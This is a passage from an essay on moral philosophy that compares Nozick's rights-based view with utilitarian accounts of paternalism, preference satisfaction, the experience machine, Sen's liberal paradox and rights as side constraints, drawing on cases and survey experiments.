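The American philosopher Stephen Darwall, whose books include *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), explains this sort of sovereignty by distinguishing respect from care. Caring for someone means wanting her life to go well for her own sake, so what we want for her depends on what is good for her. Respecting her means recognising her authority to make certain decisions herself and to demand that others let her make them.

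A mother may make her six-year-old son finish his vegetables. When he comes to dinner at 40, the vegetables may be just as good for him and she may care about him just as much, but it would be insulting to withhold his pudding until he had eaten them, because the decision is now his. Darwall thinks paternalism is wrong mainly because it ignores this authority, not because paternalists are often mistaken about our good. The doctor in Refusal could therefore care deeply about the woman and still fail to respect her. Another doctor might let her go home without caring what happened to her.

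If Darwall is right, Hare's argument from equal concern leaves out people's authority. It may describe impartial care very well, but someone could care impartially for everybody without recognising that anyone had authority over anything.

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that giving great weight to what a patient wants is not enough to acknowledge his authority. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he does not think the procedure is worth the risk, and he refuses. His doctor could take his refusal very seriously, weigh it against everything else and operate anyway.

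More surprisingly, Groll thinks that she could fail to respect Bob's will even if she did what he wanted because he wanted it. Suppose that she puts the benefit of the tube at 40 and counts Bob's opposition as 45 against. She leaves him alone because he objects, but if she had put the benefit at 50, she would have operated. She has treated what Bob wants as one consideration, though a heavy one, in working out what would be best for him. Groll would say that she treats his will as "substantially" decisive. To treat it as "structurally" decisive, she would have to accept that his refusal settles what she should do, rather than weigh it against the benefits of operating.

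The idea draws partly on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that an authority's decisions replace some of the reasons we would otherwise act on. Football players treat a referee's decisions this way. A player who leaves the field only because he finds the referee's opinion slightly more convincing than his own has not accepted the referee's authority to decide.

Groll's distinction also helps with cases where a person has not yet formed any wish. In one example, Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. It has never occurred to Ernest that anyone might do this, but he would be very upset to find out. Philosophers usually define paternalism as acting against someone's will. Sabina does not do that, yet her behaviour seems paternalistic. To cover such cases, *Internal and External Paternalism* widens the definition to include acting with indifference to a person's values.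 Groll would say that Sabina never treats the matter as Ernest's to decide.

It is less clear which right a paternalist infringes. According to *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022), a reply to Groll, Groll thinks that each competent adult has a right to be the only one who acts solely or overridingly for that adult's own good. The reply argues that this is the wrong right. The doctor in Refusal infringes a more ordinary right, because he treats the woman's body without her permission. He would infringe it equally if he sedated her to test a new drug for his own research. If there is also a special right against paternalism, then the kindly doctor wrongs her in a way that the researcher does not, which is hard to believe. But Sabina does not touch Ernest or take anything from him, so if he has a complaint, neither a right over his body and property nor Nozick's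 ban on aggression explains it.

Utilitarians can agree with much of this, because they can say that authority matters because of its effects on people's lives. Patients who know they have the final say can go to hospital without fear, tell their doctors the truth and make plans that nobody will upset. So a utilitarian may want doctors to treat a refusal as settling the matter, as Groll describes, because patients do better when doctors think this way.

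This explains well why hospitals should have such a rule. But if a doctor were never wrong about what would be good for his patients, and could override them without anyone finding out, a utilitarian would lose most of the reason for giving them authority over their own treatment. Darwall could say that their authority mattered just as much as before, since it never depended on their being better judges than their doctor.

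A utilitarian could respond that running one's own life is part of welfare. Forced treatment would then always harm a patient in some way, even if she never found out about it. But the doctor in Refusal would weigh this harm against the value of 40 years in which the woman ran her own life, and he would probably conclude that he should treat her. If her refusal settles the matter whatever the result of this comparison, her authority can't exist only for the sake of her welfare.

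If the woman's refusal is respected, she dies, and someone who defends her authority can't say that having it made her better off. Those who find this too hard to accept could hold that a person's authority usually settles the matter, but that a slight interference is permissible when it would prevent a disaster. Hiding Fatima's keys for one evening might then be permissible if it would save her hearing. But sedating a woman who has clearly refused and then operating on her is not a slight interference. Groll himself regards paternalism as presumptively objectionable, not as always wrong, and he ends by explaining the wrong in terms of a competent person's sound judgement rather than her authority.

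### Choices made in ignorance

Patients often refuse treatment because they have the facts wrong. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only when a person's choice is not voluntary enough to count as her own, for instance because she is ignorant, deluded or under threat, or when he needs time to find out whether it is voluntary enough. A hard paternalist will also override fully voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. DRZE's *Medical paternalism* draws a similar line in medical ethics between weak and strong paternalism, but its test is whether the patient is capable of giving or withholding approval, and a capable patient can still be badly misinformed.

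Mill gives the classic example of soft paternalism. A man is about to step onto a bridge, unaware that it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks we may seize him and pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river.

Suppose that Nadia has a heart condition. She will live another 10 years without an operation, or another 40 if she has the operation and survives it. She has misread a leaflet and believes that nine in ten patients die during the operation, when one in twenty does. On her figures, she would live another 4 years on average if she had the operation (a tenth of 40), so she refuses it. On the correct figures, she would live another 38.

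The doctor should tell her about her mistake. But suppose she collapses before he can, and he must operate within minutes or lose the chance. Because he knows about her mistake, a soft paternalist would let him operate. If instead he tells her the true risk and she still refuses, because she can't bear the thought of anyone opening her chest, only a hard paternalist would let him operate.

Someone who thinks that respect means honouring people's wishes can accept a good deal of soft paternalism. If ignorance can spoil a person's consent, as it would for a sailor who agreed to check a valve without knowing that the room was about to flood, it can presumably spoil a refusal as well. But while discounting the sailor's "yes" leaves the captain without permission, discounting Nadia's "no" does not give the doctor permission, because she has not said yes to anything. To justify operating, he must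 also appeal to what she would have wanted or to what is good for her. Appealing to what she would have wanted seems more respectful, and it is easy to do in her case, since she refused only because she wanted to live longer.

The case is harder if Nadia hears the correct figure and does not believe it. In a sense she is still ignorant, but if doctors may treat disbelief as ignorance, they may override anyone who disagrees with them about the facts. Feinberg thought that voluntariness comes in degrees, and that we should demand more of it when a choice is more dangerous and harder to reverse. This seems sensible, but if a doctor demands enough of it, almost no refusal of life-saving treatment will count as voluntary, and soft paternalism will then permit nearly everything that hard paternalism does. It would be safer to ask whether Nadia understands what the doctors have told her than whether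 she agrees with them.

### Experiments on restricting other people's choices

Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail*, studied how Americans respond when a stranger is about to make a mistake. An online worker could choose a bonus of $4 for certain or a gamble with an equal chance of $10 or nothing. Participants learned that the worker would choose the gamble because she had the odds wrong, and that she would prefer the $4 if she knew the true odds.

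The researchers recruited 8,004 adults in 2019, with quotas to make them resemble the general population. Half could take the gamble away, so that the worker received $4, and the other half could tell her the true odds. Either intervention would leave her with $4. The researchers also varied whether the worker had miscalculated the odds herself or had received false information.

| What the participant could do | Intervened when the worker had miscalculated | Intervened when the worker had received false information |
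|---|---|---|
| Take the gamble away | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| Tell her the true odds | 85.9% | 87.5% |

If people cared only about what the worker ended up with, the two rows would show equal rates of intervention. It made very little difference who was at fault for the mistake, and Republicans behaved much like everyone else.

Some participants may have left the gamble alone because they thought it was better for the worker, since it pays $5 on average. The researchers checked this in a second study with 6,033 new participants. Some had to give the worker either the $4 or the gamble, without letting her choose, and 69.8% gave her the $4. Among those who could take the gamble away, only 35.4% did so. Bartling and colleagues infer from the difference that about 34% of people think the worker would be better off with the $4 but will not take away her choice in order to give it to her. They estimate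 that another 53% consider only her welfare, including about 18% who think the gamble is better for her.

The researchers call removing the gamble a "hard" intervention because it takes away an option. In Feinberg's terms it would be soft paternalism, since the worker is choosing in ignorance and the participant gives her what she would choose if she knew the facts. Many Americans therefore seem more reluctant to interfere than Feinberg was. But only a few dollars were at stake, and someone who would let a stranger take a bad gamble might still pull Mill's man off the bridge.

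*What Motivates Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) studies people who might disapprove of what others want. In 2018, 303 participants in Cologne decided which of three payment options to make available to another person. In one version, the options were nothing now and €15 in six months; €2 now and €12 later; or €4 now and €2 later. The participants' own pay did not depend on what they allowed, and they could send advice instead of removing an option.

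On average, participants removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 38% never removed anything. When participants restricted the choice, they usually said that this was better for the chooser, and one wrote, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

Economists often justify such restrictions by saying that people give in to immediate rewards. The participants did not seem to be correcting this weakness, because they interfered slightly more when all the payments came at least a week later and none was immediate. Nor did they seem to be protecting others from temptations they gave in to themselves, since those who were most patient with their own money required the most patience from others. Participants also tended to assume, wrongly, that other people would choose much as they did. Their opinions about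 real policies showed the same pattern, with lighter drinkers keener on raising alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

This supports Mill's argument from knowledge. He complained that when the public interferes in people's private lives, it considers only its own preferences. The participants in Cologne did better than that, since they were stricter with impatient choosers who regretted their impatience than with those who were happy with it. But Ambuehl and colleagues still found well-meaning people imposing their own ideals on strangers, partly because of false beliefs about what the strangers wanted. A utilitarian deciding whether to trust officials or doctors with such powers should take this seriously.

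It has no bearing on a case in which the doctor knows that the treatment would be good for the patient. The American results are more relevant, because participants knew what the worker would prefer and many still would not choose for her. But a majority can be wrong about when to interfere, as Mill insisted, and also about when not to. The results also do not show why people held back. Hare could say that they were following a useful habit of leaving other people's decisions alone, learned in situations where they knew much less. Darwall could say that they recognised the worker's authority to decide, even though she was about to decide badly.

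## If welfare is getting what one wants, does the disagreement disappear?

The doctor in Refusal can claim to be helping the woman only if what is good for her differs from what she wants. A hedonist thinks the two differ, since treatment would give her 40 pleasant years. A preference utilitarian thinks her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers, and she prefers to go home. Nozick would send her home too. If utilitarians measured welfare by preferences, their disagreement with him might seem to disappear.

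In the twentieth century many utilitarians started to measure welfare by whether people get what they want. Economists found preferences easier to work with than pleasures, because people's choices give some evidence of what they prefer, while nobody can see how much pleasure they feel. Philosophers had the further reason that people seem to want many things besides pleasant experiences. Nozick gave the most famous example.

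### The experience machine

Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can give you any experience you like by stimulating your brain. You float in a tank with electrodes attached, believing that you are really making a friend or writing a great novel. Every two years you come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

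Nozick expects us to refuse and suggests three reasons. We want to write the novel, not merely to feel as though we were writing it. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. And the machine confines us to a man-made world, with no contact with any deeper reality. He then imagines a transformation machine, which turns us into the sort of person we would like to be, and a result machine, which produces in the world any result we would have produced. He is most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us. Perhaps, he says, we want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

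The machine also shows why hedonists have trouble objecting when someone's decision is overridden. Suppose Martin refuses to plug in, and his wife connects him while he is asleep. He will never find out. His ordinary life would have contained 50 units of pleasure, and his life in the tank will contain 90. A hedonist has to say that she has made him 40 units better off. A preference utilitarian can say that she has harmed him, because he wanted a real life and no longer has one.

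But preference utilitarians cannot say that the machine would be bad for everyone. If Martin's brother longs to plug in, on their view plugging in would be good for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this conflicts with most people's judgement about such a life. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions whether theories based on desire escape Nozick's example. Nozick would presumably let the brother plug in, since he opposed paternalism, but he could add that the brother was making a terrible mistake. Someone who thinks that welfare is getting what one wants would find it harder to say this.

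### Reversing the case

For decades philosophers treated the experience machine as a decisive objection to hedonism. When they began asking other people about it, the answers depended heavily on how they described the scenario.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's case to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the set-up, such as a worry that it might break down. Philosophers are not obviously better at accepting the set-up. The Internet Encyclopedia describes a study by Guido Löhr in which 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the case wrongly in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

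Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the case by asking people whether they would leave the machine. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education retold, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want him to unplug you. Weijers and Richard Rowland then each asked people to choose for a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. The figures below come from these studies.

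| What participants imagined | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| They are in the real world and may plug in | 84% |
| They have always been in the machine, and real life would be in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They have always been in the machine, and real life would be a millionaire's in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris has spent half his life in each, and the machine is far more enjoyable | 45% |
| Boris has spent half his life in each, and both are equally enjoyable | 90% |

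De Brigard inferred that people refuse the machine because they dislike giving up the life they have, whether or not it is real. Status quo bias is the psychologists' term for an irrational preference for things as they are. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that aversion to risk may also influence the choice. The 13% is poor evidence for these explanations, because it was only 3 people out of 24, and they were choosing whether to go to prison. The 50% is better evidence, since few people would turn down Monaco because they expected to be uncomfortable there. But people might also stay in the machine because leaving could mean losing everyone they know, an explanation that Basil Smith proposed and *Experience machine experiments* discusses. If Smith is right, people who stay are sensible rather than biased.

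Weijers's results suggest that status quo bias only partly explains why people reject the machine. In an earlier survey, 60% of participants thought that Boris should choose the machine when he had spent half his life in it, and 48% thought so when he had only been offered a place. Removing the status quo therefore made a difference of 12 points. But even 48% is three times the 16% who would plug in themselves. Choosing for someone else seems to make people more willing to put pleasure first, which is a reason to doubt that we are good judges of what strangers would want.

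Rowland (2017) objects in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Weijers's version does not test hedonism. Boris would enjoy the machine much more, so someone who values both pleasure and reality could reasonably tell him to take the pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 participants chose the real one. A hedonist ought to think the lives equally good, but the form did not offer that answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia calls a serious mistake. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

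A better objection to Rowland's version is that if Boris loses nothing by living in reality, even a participant who is almost certain that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case she is wrong. So the 90% figure doesn't measure how much people value reality, though it does make it hard to believe that most of them are convinced hedonists. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino had people choose for others whose beliefs differed from the truth. Of the participants, 42% treated welfare as independent of the other person's beliefs, 22% as depending only on those beliefs, and 29% as depending on both the beliefs and the truth.

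Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. A pill changes how someone feels about her life but leaves her in it, with the same friends and job. The higher acceptance rate fits Nozick's suggestion that people want to do things and not just seem to do them, but it also fits a dislike of tanks and electrodes.

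A preference utilitarian needs to claim only that many people want things other than pleasant experiences, and that it is better for them to get what they want. She doesn't need to prove that reality is good for people whether they want it or not, and none of this proves it.

### Harsanyi's principle

John Harsanyi was the economist who did most to build a utilitarian theory on this claim. His "principle of preference autonomy" holds that the final test of what is good or bad for a person is her own wants and preferences. If she would rather watch football than opera, the principle rules out an expert's claim to know that opera is better for her. Harsanyi defends the principle in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), and de Vita takes it as a starting point for criticism in *Individual preferences and social justice*.

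Suppose that in Refusal the woman's preference for going home without treatment has a strength of 70, and her desire to see her garden next spring has a strength of 30. Harsanyi's principle favours sending her home, by 70 to 30. Nozick reaches the same conclusion without the figures, because she has refused. The hedonist's grid, with 40 years in one box and zero in the other, favoured treating her.

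Nozick and a utilitarian who equates welfare with getting what one wants will still disagree about some cases that concern only one person. In *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences*, Chappell distinguishes two ways to oppose paternalism. One is to defer to what a person ultimately prefers, rather than to our own theory of what is good for her. The other is to defer also to her right to choose imprudently, for instance by satisfying a weak preference now when this will frustrate a strong one later. Suppose that Fatima's wish to hear tonight's concert without earplugs has a strength of 20, and that doing so would damage her hearing. At 50, she will have a wish to hear her grandchildren, with a strength of 80. Someone who adds up her preferences over her whole life may hide her car keys to keep her from going, but Nozick would not.

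Still, the two sides are now much closer. A preference utilitarian will usually let competent adults run their own lives, and can say she does so for their sake. If the disagreement were only about cases like opera and earplugs, it would probably be resolved.

In Transplant, suppose each of the six people wants to live with a strength of 100. The young man's wish counts for 100 and the five patients' wishes count for 500 in total, so a preference utilitarian who considers only these wishes will have the surgeon operate. The utilitarian overrides the young man's wish, but she gives it the same weight as each of the others and does not replace it with her own idea of what would be good for him.

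Nozick asks who is entitled to decide what happens to the young man's heart, rather than adding up the wishes. His answer is the young man, who has said no. Even if the young man were gloomy and his wish to live had a strength of only 10, the surgeon would still need his permission.

So satisfying a person's wishes is different from honouring them. If a farmer wants rain and it rains, his wish is satisfied, but nobody has honoured it. If the surgeon accepts the young man's refusal and a bus kills him outside the hospital, she has honoured his decision although his wish to live is frustrated. Honouring a decision means letting it settle what one does to the person who made it. Groll made a similar point about a doctor who follows a patient's will only because it outweighs the benefits of treatment.

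Chappell thinks that defenders of the young man are too quick to claim that autonomy supports their side. He discusses Footbridge, where pushing a large man off a bridge would save five people on the tracks. He complains that critics say respect for autonomy requires us to defer to the man about what happens to his body, but never say that it requires us to defer to the five about what we let happen to theirs. If autonomy is valuable because it gives people the futures they want, then pushing the man gives five people such a future instead of one.

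One can reply that each of the five already has the final say over what anyone does to his own body. He can refuse an operation or a blood transfusion, but he cannot decide that the man on the bridge will be used to save him. Deferring to the five about their rescue would let them decide what happens to someone else's body. This seems right, but it assumes that people have a claim against others using their bodies and no equally strong claim to be rescued. Chappell is correct that the word "autonomy" does not explain why we should assume this. He thinks the best reason is that everyone does better in a society where nobody may kill people or use their bodies without permission, which is the kind of reason Hare gave.

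### Leaving some preferences out

Even preference utilitarians have doubted that every preference should count. Suppose 200 spectators each have a preference of strength 1 to see an innocent man suffer, and he has a preference of strength 100 to escape. If every preference counts, theirs together outweigh his.

Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that our concern for other people rests on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt somebody else out of malice. This reasoning concerns the spectators' motives, so Harsanyi seems to protect the victim without appealing to rights.

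The protection is narrow, though. A thief who wants my car may bear me no malice and be just as happy with a similar car that nobody owned. Harsanyi's exclusion then leaves his preference in the sum, and if he wants the car with a strength of 30 and I want to keep it with a strength of 25, his preference outweighs mine. We could call his preference antisocial because the car is mine, but then we would be using my right to the car to decide which preferences count. A utilitarian would do better to count his preference and point out that theft makes everybody less secure.

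Excluding malice also creates a problem for Harsanyi's own theory. The spectators really do want to see the man suffer, so if welfare is getting what one wants, disappointing them makes them worse off. Most of us think their disappointment should not matter, but a theory that excludes it no longer counts each person's welfare by that person's own standard.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a wider exclusion. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he distinguished a person's preferences about her own enjoyment of goods and opportunities from her "external" preferences about what other people should get. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim and 50 want to see plays. Another 20, who never swim, admire athletes and want the swimmers to have their pool. If the town counts all of them, the pool wins by 60 to 50.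 Dworkin objects that the swimmers then get extra weight because other people approve of them, which is a form of double counting.

Hart disagreed, in the essay where he also criticised Nozick on taxation. He argued that the town counts each of the 20 admirers once, like everyone else, and that ignoring them because their preference is unselfish would treat them as less than the swimmers' equals. This reply is strong if the decision is seen as a vote, but weaker if the aim is to find out how much each person stands to gain, since the admirers will not use the pool.

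Dworkin openly appeals to rights. He thought that a government could not in practice separate voters' external preferences from the rest, so people need rights to stop a majority from acting on its contempt for them. Such a right corrects a biased count of preferences. It can protect a religious minority from neighbours who despise it, but it does not help the young man, because the five patients only want to live and need not despise him.

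Chappell considers excluding what he calls "busybody" preferences. He imagines a young man who wants to leave a traditional religious community while everyone else in it dearly wants him to stay. If his wish to leave has a strength of 50, and 300 others each have a wish of strength 1 that he stay, adding up all the wishes would favor his staying. Chappell finds it appealing to give the others' wishes no weight, since it is the young man's own life. He then supposes that a magical curse will kill the remaining members if anyone leaves. In that case they want him to stay because they want to go on living. That wish counts because it is about their own lives, and the young man may have to give up his dreams.

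This exclusion comes closest to the idea of a personal sphere in which each of us is in charge, and it raises the question of where the sphere ends. Suppose Dora wants to marry Paul, but he does not want to marry her. Her wish is about her own life as well as his. If we count it, and she wants the marriage more than he dreads it, Paul's marrying her would be the better outcome. If we refuse to count it because whom Paul marries is up to Paul, we are relying on an idea of who may decide what, which is very close to a right. Chappell could count Dora's wish and say that people do much better when nobody has to marry against their will. That is true, but it is an argument from consequences and does not depend on excluding busybodies.

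These exclusions do not change the sum in Transplant much. Suppose that the relatives' desires for the patients to live have a combined strength of 200. The mother's desire for the young man to live has a strength of 50, and an old enemy's desire for him to die has a strength of 20.

| Preferences that count | For operating | Against operating |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preferences | 720 | 150 |
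| Everyone's except antisocial ones | 700 | 150 |
| Only people's preferences about their own lives | 500 | 100 |

We could save the young man by ignoring any preference that the surgeon can satisfy only by using someone's body without his consent. The 500 would no longer count, and she would have to let him go home. But wanting to live is neither malicious nor meddlesome, so our only reason to ignore it would be that the heart is his, and we would then be writing his right into the rules for counting.

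### Informed and adaptive preferences

Another repair deals with misinformed or irrational preferences. Nadia refused an operation because she had misread a leaflet, and she would have died young if her doctor had done what she said. To handle such cases, Harsanyi distinguished the preferences a person shows from her true preferences, which are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. By this definition, Nadia's true preference is to have the operation, even though she refused it.

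This gives the right answer for Nadia, but it moves preference utilitarianism away from Nozick again. If only true preferences count, a doctor who is sure his patient has reasoned badly can override her and say he is giving her what she really wants. Nobody can check this by asking her, because the preference he claims to follow belongs to a better-informed version of her who does not exist. Suppose the woman in Refusal would prefer treatment if she thought about it more calmly. Harsanyi's principle, which was supposed to leave the judgement with her, would then favour sedating her.

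Defining welfare as getting what one wants may even lead back to pleasure. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for preferring informed preferences to actual ones should take him all the way to happiness. The difficulty with counting preferences is that people care about each other. Suppose that a boy's recovery from an illness makes him 10 units happier and his mother 3 units happier. She also wanted him to recover for his own sake, regardless of how she would feel, with a strength of 5. Adding that preference raises the total from 13 to 18, but it counts the boy's recovery again, as would adding the same concern from anyone else. The article would include the mother's gladness and leave out her further concern. However, someone who measures welfare by happiness must then explain what is wrong with connecting Martin to the experience machine.

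People's preferences can also adapt to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose two equally able sisters grow up in a village where few girls go to school. Mina still wants to become a doctor, with a strength of 60. Sara has stopped hoping for it, and her desire has fallen to 10. A charity that has one scholarship and maximises satisfied preferences will give it to Mina. Worse, if the village had taught both girls to want nothing beyond housework, the charity would have hardly any reason to help either of them.

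A preference utilitarian can answer that Sara would want much more if she knew what a doctor's life was like. Perhaps she would, but her preferences might be different after medical school, after ten years of marriage or after a month in the city, and it is unclear which of these would be her true preferences. Welfarism judges social arrangements only by how well off people are in their own terms. De Vita concludes that it is a very defective morality and looks for a standard of well-being that does not depend on what each person happens to want.

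Someone who respects people's wishes faces a milder version of the problem. If Sara, as an adult, decides to stay at home, Nozick would not let anyone force her to go to school. But he can respect her decision without concluding that she has a good life or that the village treated her well. The preference utilitarian uses Sara's wants to measure how well her life is going, so a want that grew out of a bad upbringing distorts the measurement, whereas Nozick uses her decision only to settle what others may do to her.

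*Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, an article in *Utilitas*, ties respect for persons to their autonomous preferences. This seems a sensible way to handle Sara's case, because it lets us ask how far a preference is really her own. But it cannot settle Transplant, because all six people's wishes to live may be as autonomous as wishes ever are.

### Two readers and one book

In 1970, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen showed that even a very small amount of personal choice can conflict with the Pareto principle, the requirement that society rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. This requirement is much weaker than utilitarianism. Preference utilitarians have to accept it if they count all preferences, because an outcome that everyone prefers satisfies more preferences in total.

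In Sen's example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's once-banned novel, and two possible readers, a prude and a lewd man. The prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose the other man to it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought. His second choice is to read it himself, and he thinks it would be a waste if nobody did. Now suppose each man may decide whether to read the book himself.

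1. Between the prude's reading the book and nobody's reading it, the prude should decide. He would rather not read it, so society ranks nobody's reading it above his reading it.
2. Between the lewd man's reading it and nobody's reading it, the lewd man should decide. He wants to read it, so society ranks his reading it above nobody's reading it.
3. Both men prefer that the prude should read it rather than the lewd man. By the Pareto principle, society ranks the prude's reading it above the lewd man's reading it.

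The rankings form a cycle. Society ranks the lewd man reading the book above nobody reading it, nobody reading it above the prude reading it, and the prude reading it above the lewd man reading it, so whatever happens, society ranks some other outcome higher.

The circle can arise even when the two people's choices have no outcome in common, as both men's choices do in the case where nobody reads the book. Nozick presents the paradox with four outcomes, W, X, Y and Z. Person A has the right to decide between X and Y, and person B between Z and W. A ranks the outcomes W, X, Y, Z, and B ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Everyone prefers W to X, A chooses X over Y, everyone prefers Y to Z, and B chooses Z over W, which completes the circle.

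A preference utilitarian would decide what to do about the book by considering how strongly each man favours each outcome. The made-up figures below show this, with each man's least favourite outcome at zero. The last column leaves out each man's preferences about whether the other reads the book. It gives the prude 4 for not having to read it (10 minus 6) and the lewd man 8 for reading it.

| Who reads the book | Prude | Lewd man | Total | Total without busybody preferences |
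|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | 6 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| The lewd man | 0 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

If all preferences count, the best outcome is that the man who hates the book reads it and the man who wants it does not. If busybody preferences do not count, it is better for the man who wants the book to read it. Chappell's exclusion of those preferences therefore gives the same result as respecting each man's choices, but it does so by rejecting the outcome both men prefer.

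Nozick thinks the paradox arises from a mistake about what rights do. Sen treats a person's right to choose between two outcomes as a right to determine which of them society ranks higher. On Nozick's view, rights do not enter into the ranking. When people exercise their rights, they fix some features of the world, and society may then choose among the remaining possibilities. If I have a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and I choose Massachusetts, there is no point in ranking the outcomes in which I live in New York.

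The prude exercises his right by not reading the book and the lewd man exercises his by reading it, which leaves society nothing to rank. Nozick also considers ranking the outcomes first and letting people exercise their rights within that ranking. He asks why we shouldn't then just select the top outcome and forget about rights. If that outcome leaves people some choices, something will have to stop them from using those choices to change it. He takes this to support his wider claim that keeping a society to any favoured pattern requires constant interference with what people do.

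His reply removes the circularity. It also explains why the totals in Transplant, 500 to 100, do not trouble him. By refusing, the young man has already settled what happens to his heart, so operating on him is not among the options the surgeon may rank.

Sen replied to Nozick in *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976). Nozick's procedure ends with the lewd man reading the book, and both men would rather the prude had read it. So the conflict between personal choice and unanimous preference remains, and Nozick has decided it in favour of choice. Sen also thought we can sensibly ask whether one state of affairs is better than another after people have exercised their rights, and that Nozick's reply gives us no way to answer.

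Nozick could accept the first point. He never promised that people who exercise their rights will end up with what they all prefer, and he can say that the two men are free to make a bargain. The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd man agrees not to. Each would waive a right for something he wants more, and they would reach the outcome they both prefer without being forced. Sen doubted that such bargains were an attractive solution, because someone would have to make sure that the prude was really reading the book and that the lewd man wasn't. A society that monitored people's private reading to enforce such agreements would not be very liberal.

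He himself suggested weakening the Pareto principle. A person may have a preference about another's life and yet not want it to count when society decides. The prude might say that he would hate the lewd man to read the book, but that it is none of his business. If at least one of them is willing to set such a preference aside, step 3 no longer follows and the circle breaks.

A preference utilitarian could respect this by counting only the preferences that people want her to count. One of the five patients might then tell the surgeon that he desperately wants to live, but does not want his wish to count as a reason for killing the young man who has come for a check-up. If all five said so, her sum would be 100 to zero in the young man's favour. If none did, it would still be 500 to 100 against him, and Nozick would ask why the young man's life should depend on what the patients said.

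## Why not violate one person's rights to prevent more violations?

A surgeon who wanted as few violations of rights as possible would not kill the young man in Transplant, since killing him would violate his rights and letting the five patients die would not violate theirs. Nozick thought that someone who reasons this way still gives rights the wrong place in morality, even though the reasoning protects the young man in this case.

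Nozick calls the view that we should minimize the total violations of rights, weighted by how serious they are, a "utilitarianism of rights". It keeps the utilitarian's method of choosing the act with the best total. Nozick imagines a mob, enraged by a crime, that is killing and burning its way through part of a town. An official could calm the mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If this would prevent enough murders, a utilitarian of rights must tell the official to do it.

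A simpler case, Lorry, has no crowd. Walter has sent a driverless lorry towards three people he wants dead. Agnes can stop it only by pushing Bernard in front of it, which will kill him, and Bernard has not agreed to die. Bernard and the three people are all strangers to her.

| Choice | Deaths | Murders |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon operates | 1 | 1 |
| The surgeon leaves the young man alone | 5 | 0 |
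| Agnes pushes Bernard | 1 | 1 |
| Agnes leaves Bernard alone | 3 | 3 |

The utilitarian of rights spares the young man but has Bernard killed, although the surgeon would do much the same thing to the young man as Agnes would do to Bernard. She spares the young man because an illness, not a murderer, threatens the five patients.

She might try counting wrongful choices instead of murders. Walter has already made his, so if Agnes pushes Bernard there will be two wrongful choices rather than one. But this count favours sparing Bernard only because Agnes arrived after Walter had made his choice. As Nozick notes, violating one person's rights might distract other people from a violation they are planning, or remove their motive for it. If Walter were about to send three lorries, one at each victim, and seeing Bernard die would make him give up, pushing Bernard would reduce the number of wrongful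 choices from three to one.

Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints, so Bernard's right limits what Agnes may do about Walter. He contrasts the instruction "Don't use people in specified ways" with "Minimize the use in specified ways of persons as means". Someone who follows the second may have to use a person in the same way she is trying to minimise.

Nozick then asks whether his own view is irrational: "If nonviolation of C is so important, shouldn't that be the goal?" The question arises from a charge of inconsistency against the defender of an "ultraminimal" state, which protects only those who pay for protection. This defender says that rights matter enormously, yet will not tax anyone to protect the rights of the poor. Nozick replies that this is inconsistent only if the defender's goal is to minimise violations. A defender who thinks that taxing people for others' benefit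 violates their rights, and who treats those rights as constraints, can consistently refuse to do so. Nozick adds that the position may still be unacceptable even if it is consistent.

### Scheffler's challenge

Philosophers who believe in constraints of this kind are called deontologists. Samuel Scheffler challenged them to say what the constraints are for. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994), he argues that people may give their own interests extra weight because each person has a personal point of view. He finds no similar rationale for restricting what people may do to others.

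It is hard to find a reason why Agnes must not kill Bernard to prevent the three murders, because whatever makes killing him wrong seems equally true of killing the three. If it is wrong because he has only one life, each of them has only one life too. If it is wrong because it treats him as a thing to get rid of or use, Walter treats the three that way. The worse we say murder is, the stranger it seems that Agnes must allow three murders rather than commit one.

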